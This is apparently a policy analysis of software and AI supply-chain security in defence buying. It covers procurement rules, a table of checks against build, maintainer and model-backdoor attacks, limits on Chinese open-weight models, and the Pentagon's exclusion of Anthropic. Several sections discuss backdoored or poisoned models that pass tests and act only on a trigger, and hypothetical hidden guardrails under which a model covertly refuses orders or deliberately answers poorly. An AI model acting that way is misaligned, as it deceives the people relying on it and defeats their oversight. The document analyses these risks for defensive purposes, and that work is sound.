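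Limiting what software is permitted to do reduces the harm if every earlier check fails. In June 2021 CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all of Orion's outgoing connections would have neutralised the backdoor. CISA had seen victims with this setup who suffered no further intrusion. Such evidence from a real attack that a precaution worked is rare, though not every customer could have blocked these connections easily.

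A drone's object detector only needs to read video and report boxes around the objects it finds, so the operating system can deny it access to the radio, the flight controls and the vendor's login keys. But operating systems usually give permissions to a whole program, so a malicious package inside the detector can do whatever the detector can, including leaving a vehicle out of its reports.

### The eight-nation guidance of March 2026

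New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published guidance issued by agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. The agencies ask organisations to require both software bills of materials (SBOMs) and AI bills of materials (AIBOMs).

The agencies recommend quarantining outside data on an isolated system and running automated tests for malicious content before moving it to internal systems. They recommend using safe file formats for models and keeping a registry of versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. Each new version has to pass the same checks before use. The agencies also want staff to keep testing models after deployment and to protect the reference data, because comparisons with poisoned data are unreliable.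 For hardware, they ask for signed drivers and verified boot, in which a machine checks its own software as it starts.

The guidance also suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, since an attacker would have to corrupt all the models in the same way to avoid detection. It is a weaker check than Wheeler's because models often disagree for reasons unrelated to an attack, and a backdoor causes a disagreement only when its trigger appears. The agencies accept that the method may be too costly for lower-risk systems.

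They are cautious about commercial scanners, whose effectiveness they say is hard to verify. They also say that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model can disrupt malware hidden in its weights, but often reduces its performance. Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning disrupts a backdoor in the model's behaviour.

The document lists a broad range of measures for any organisation and leaves readers to decide which to take first. A defence buyer would have to add much of what matters most, such as tests on the actual drone and a plan for updating isolated equipment.

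### The checks against three kinds of attack

The verdicts below are inferences from how each attack worked, except where the real events tested the check. The last column assumes the attacker put the backdoor in the published vision model before the drone vendor downloaded it.

| Check | Poisoned build (SolarWinds) | Hostile maintainer (XZ Utils) | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM or AIBOM | Little help: the list would have looked normal, and customers already knew they had Orion | Limited the harm: faster search for affected systems after discovery | Limits the harm: shows which products share the model once someone exposes it |
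| Pinned hashes | No help: the hash would have matched the altered release | Limited the harm: projects pinned to older versions stayed safe until they updated | No help: the vendor would pin the backdoored file |
| Code or model signing | No help: SolarWinds signed the altered program | No help: Tan was entitled to publish releases | No help: the publisher or vendor would sign the altered weights |
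| Provenance record | Might have prevented it, if every build had used a fresh machine | Probably would have revealed it: the archive did not match the repository | Little help: the record can't show what the weights learned |
| Reproducible build | Would have revealed it, if someone outside the build system had rebuilt the program | Would have revealed it only through a comparison with a build from the repository | No help: training does not give the same weights twice |
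| Diverse double-compiling | No help: the attackers changed the source file, not the compiler | No help: the compiler was honest | No help: weights have no source code to compile |
| TUF or Uptane | No help: the right keys would have approved the update | Might have prevented it, if a second, careful maintainer had to sign | No help: the system would deliver the backdoored model securely |
| Staged release and rollback | Little help: the backdoor waited up to two weeks and stayed unused on most networks | Limited the harm: most distributions that adopted it had it only in test versions when Freund found it | Little help: the trigger is unlikely to appear during the trial, though rollback helps after discovery if an older model is clean |
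| Few privileges | Limited the harm: blocked outgoing connections cut the backdoor off from its operators | Little help: the login service needs high privileges to do its job | Little help: a wrong answer needs no special permission |

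## Purchasing rules and the exclusion of suppliers

Many technical checks need material from the vendor, such as a list of components, a signed record or the source code. In the drone example, the army's contract with the vendor is its main way to get these. A defence ministry can use its buying power to make suppliers show how they build their software, and it can refuse to buy from some of them.

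### What the Pentagon requires of its suppliers

The broadest US requirement is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon began writing into contracts on 10 November 2025. Companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements taken from a NIST standard. Under the programme's schedule, many of these companies have needed a certificate from an outside assessor to win new contracts since the second phase began on 10 November 2026.

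CMMC protects the government's information on a contractor's network. Assessors do not examine the software the contractor sells, and a build server that handles only commercial code may fall outside their review. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt, and a network tool like Orion could well be such a product. Certification still helps, since a vendor with well-protected logins is harder to break into.

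Requirements for the software itself are more scattered. Paulus notes that the US Army requires its suppliers to provide SBOM data under an August 2024 policy. The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on mission software also requires an SBOM for each system it covers.

In spring 2025 the Pentagon announced a Software Fast Track to replace slow manual security approvals. Under the plan, vendors would submit SBOMs and an outside assessment, and automated tools would help judge the risk. The result would depend on accurate SBOMs, and if one left out a malicious package, the fast track could approve the product sooner.

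In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering threats such as data poisoning and tampering. This could fill much of the gap that CMMC leaves. But the drone vendor has no duty under the act until the Pentagon turns the framework into contract terms.

The White House has meanwhile loosened the rules for federal agencies in general. Under a 2022 policy, their software suppliers had to sign a standard form stating that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew that requirement as too burdensome and left each agency to decide what to ask of suppliers. Agencies can still use the form or request SBOMs.

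This change may have done little harm to security, because a vendor can sign such a form in good faith while an intruder is on its build server. But the form made a named executive answerable for a false statement, and a supplier to several agencies may now have to answer several different sets of questions.

### How far the EU's rules reach

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the Union. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also meet security requirements throughout a product's support period, including keeping an SBOM and supplying security updates.

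Paulus points out that the act exempts products made only for military use or for handling classified data. The act therefore covers an army's ordinary office software and routers, but not a drone detector made only for armed forces. The detector may benefit indirectly if its chip drivers or runtime are also sold commercially.

### Paulus's recommendations to Germany

In Germany, Paulus found that procurement and IT staff usually make decisions about software supply-chain risk case by case. She wants the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, to decide how much protection each kind of software needs and to make one office accountable for managing the risk. She found no military that had published comprehensive guidelines on the subject.

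The Bundeswehr also lacks a complete list of the software it uses. Paulus proposes that each unit keep its own inventory in a common format, because a central register would be a valuable target. She also wants more in-house specialists to look for weaknesses in the Bundeswehr's own products by attacking them.

Paulus proposes six requirements for suppliers. Suppliers would have to follow secure development practices, including protecting the build process and signing their code. They would provide SBOMs that eventually cover every transitive dependency, and state in a machine-readable form which known vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit in the product. They would also have to report whether their products are still maintained, and monitor the open-source components inside them. If a component's maintainers stopped working on it, the supplier would have to replace it, maintain it or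 pay someone else to maintain it.

The rule on maintenance would help with abandoned code, but it could be misleading in a case like XZ Utils, which looked better maintained after Jia Tan arrived because Tan was doing most of the work. A supplier would also need to ask who had taken over and how many people had to approve a release.

Paulus thinks contracts are the easiest way to enforce such requirements, since they need no new law. Yet the Bundeswehr makes little use of them. She recommends standard contract language, followed by minimum requirements in the procurement rules. She also wants lawmakers to consider making suppliers liable for defective software. The Bundeswehr can currently sue mainly for breach of contract, intent or gross negligence, and the EU's 2024 directive on product liability lets only natural persons claim damages.

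German procurement rules give officials no proper way to reject an untrustworthy supplier whose product meets every formal requirement. Staff sometimes rewrite the specifications so that the supplier can't meet them, which Paulus calls extremely inefficient and legally doubtful. She wants the law to let officials exclude such suppliers openly.

### The cost to small suppliers

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $105,000 over three years on an outside CMMC assessment and the yearly statements that go with it, not counting the security measures themselves. That averages about $35,000 a year, which is 7% of defence sales for a company that sells $500,000 a year and 0.07% for one that sells $50 million.

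Paulus warns that small firms and open-source projects might respond to strict requirements by abandoning their products. Armed forces would then depend on even fewer suppliers. She suggests easier rules or outside support for small suppliers, and generous deadlines for everyone, because many of the required practices are not yet common.

Easier rules for small vendors are risky because an attacker will look for the supplier with the weakest protection. The cPGuard attack showed how quickly someone can turn a small vendor's updates against its customers. It would be safer to set the requirements by what the software can do. A two-person company that writes code for a weapon should meet the strict rules, with the ministry paying part of the cost if necessary.

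Fast updates are harder to obtain through purchasing rules, because a reviewer has to read each new document before the force can use an update, even an urgent one. Machine-readable lists and standing approval of a vendor's build process would reduce this delay, while a form that someone has to fill in for every release would add to it.

### Chinese open-weight models

Exclusion is simplest when a government distrusts all of a country's suppliers. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, and restricted contractors' use of it in defence work.

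On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees asked for much wider limits, which would keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In a report covered by The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they call American companies' growing use of these models a security risk and name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The chairs accept that companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, but want to build up American open models instead.

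The named companies are evidence that businesses use the models widely, but not that anyone has tampered with them. The chairs' most practical argument is that removing the models later would take years. If a ministry waits for proof of a backdoor, the model might by then be in dozens of its products, with no AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) to show which ones.

CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time, and about 27% of the time when the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. The company thought the increase was probably an accidental result of political training. Even if accidental, this behaviour could harm users, and ordinary coding tests would not reveal it.

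CrowdStrike could run these tests on its own copy because DeepSeek had published the weights, and this kind of independent testing is one of the main arguments for open models. A buyer who hosts a model does not have to send data to its developer. The developer cannot change that copy or switch it off, and the buyer can test it for as long as necessary. A model that runs only on an American company's servers offers none of these protections.

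Buyers who host a model themselves are protected against later changes to it, but not against a backdoor that was there from the start, because nobody can read the weights for hidden behaviour and scanners are unreliable. This is true of American models as well as Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models would remove the danger that Beijing could order a developer to plant a backdoor, much as a software maintainer's home government might pressure him. It would not stop an outsider from poisoning an American model's training data.

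A ban on a model seems reasonable for weapons if a comparable model is available elsewhere, since the military gives up little. The case for a ban is weaker for low-risk office work on an isolated machine. Either way, the ban has to cover models derived from the banned one, or a supplier could fine-tune the weights and sell them under a new name.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded an American company as a supply-chain risk for the first time. The company, Anthropic, had refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models, but it had not planted anything in its software.

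The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

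In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

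On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March.

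### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth used two laws, which Anthropic (2026) had to challenge in different courts. The older one, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. It defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" could sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. Before using this law, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

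The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and to "manipulate" rather than subvert. This difference may partly explain why the two courts disagreed.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
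| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond, that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that the designation was arbitrary. She ruled against Anthropic on one other constitutional claim and on some claims against individual agencies.

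The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be using a "black box controlled by a hostile party". One of his reasons was the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the two limits.

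The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed. The company hands over the weights, which do not change on their own, and it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down. Any new version must replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it first. This evidence came from Anthropic's staff, but the government, which runs the systems, did not rebut it.

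Lin also concluded that the government's behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On the morning of 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive cybersecurity work. Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the company was essential to national security.

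The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but objected to the wider penalties. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

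### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

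The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Reuters, Katsas was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. He thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The same three judges had shown similar deference in April, when they refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to MeriTalk, they weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict.

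Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic fell within the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* omits the "not", evidently by mistake.) At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

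On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), an article on a small news site that quotes the petition at length, sets out its four arguments:

- **The statute.** The majority's reading gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, without any sign of hostility or bad motive.
- **Procedure.** Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required and justified this with one sentence about urgency.
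- **Due process.** An American company received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do.
- **Free speech.** Hegseth's own public attacks on the company's "ideology" were evidence of retaliation.

Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress had explained which threats it meant. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, and its members have a stake in a narrow definition.

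The full court had not announced a decision by late November, and the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to a rehearing would not mean Anthropic had won.

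### Whether a vendor's power to change its model is a threat

After the claim about access to deployed models failed, the government argued that Anthropic could change each new version before delivering it. Lawfare describes the concern as undisclosed guardrails, limits that the company might build into Claude to enforce its own moral views. Soldiers might discover one only when the model refused an order or gave a deliberately poor answer.

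Backdoored models can pass ordinary tests, so the Pentagon's tests before deployment could miss a refusal that occurs only under rare conditions. Lin noted that the government had not explained why its testing was inadequate, though it could have made a reasonable argument.

But the argument applies to every company that trains a model for the Pentagon. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A rival that had accepted "all lawful uses" could hide a backdoor just as easily, and so could a hostile employee at either company.

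The remaining question is whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic in particular. The government can argue that a company that strongly and publicly objects to certain missions has more reason than others to build in a hidden limit. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, says a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael's account of having to call for permission makes this worry more than theoretical.

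Anthropic's objections concerned the contract terms it would accept. It had no technical means to enforce its terms on the Pentagon's systems, and nobody has produced evidence that it planned to add a hidden limit. The one recorded problem with unwanted refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it, and there is no recorded evidence of malice.

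The government's reading of the section 3252 designation is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national-security system. An untrustworthy model could do serious harm in that role. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could restrict such use in other ways, so they may have been describing only the limits of the law.

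### Open refusal and covert sabotage

A supplier that openly refuses a use warns the buyer in advance. The buyer can then negotiate, accept the limit or go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. A saboteur would have good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon asked for and keep quiet, so a supplier's agreement to a contract term is almost no evidence that the weights are safe.

A supplier's open refusal can still endanger a force that depends on it. Ukraine faced this when the United States suspended jamming updates for its F-16s. But the remedies differ from those for sabotage. The force needs a second supplier, a long notice period and the right to keep using the version it already has. On the facts accepted in California, Anthropic could have withheld the next Claude model, but the installed one would have kept working.

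A hidden guardrail would count as sabotage even if the developer's motives were good, because the buyer would be relying on a function that someone had secretly disabled and would not know to arrange a substitute. A ministry could require vendors to disclose every restriction they train into a model, and could treat concealment as grounds for exclusion. It would have trouble verifying the disclosures, but a vendor that had disclosed its restrictions would have done what the contract required.

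Treating open refusal as a security threat could make suppliers less likely to disclose their objections. A supplier that expects to lose its other government business for objecting has a reason to stay silent, and the ministry would then know less about the software it was buying.
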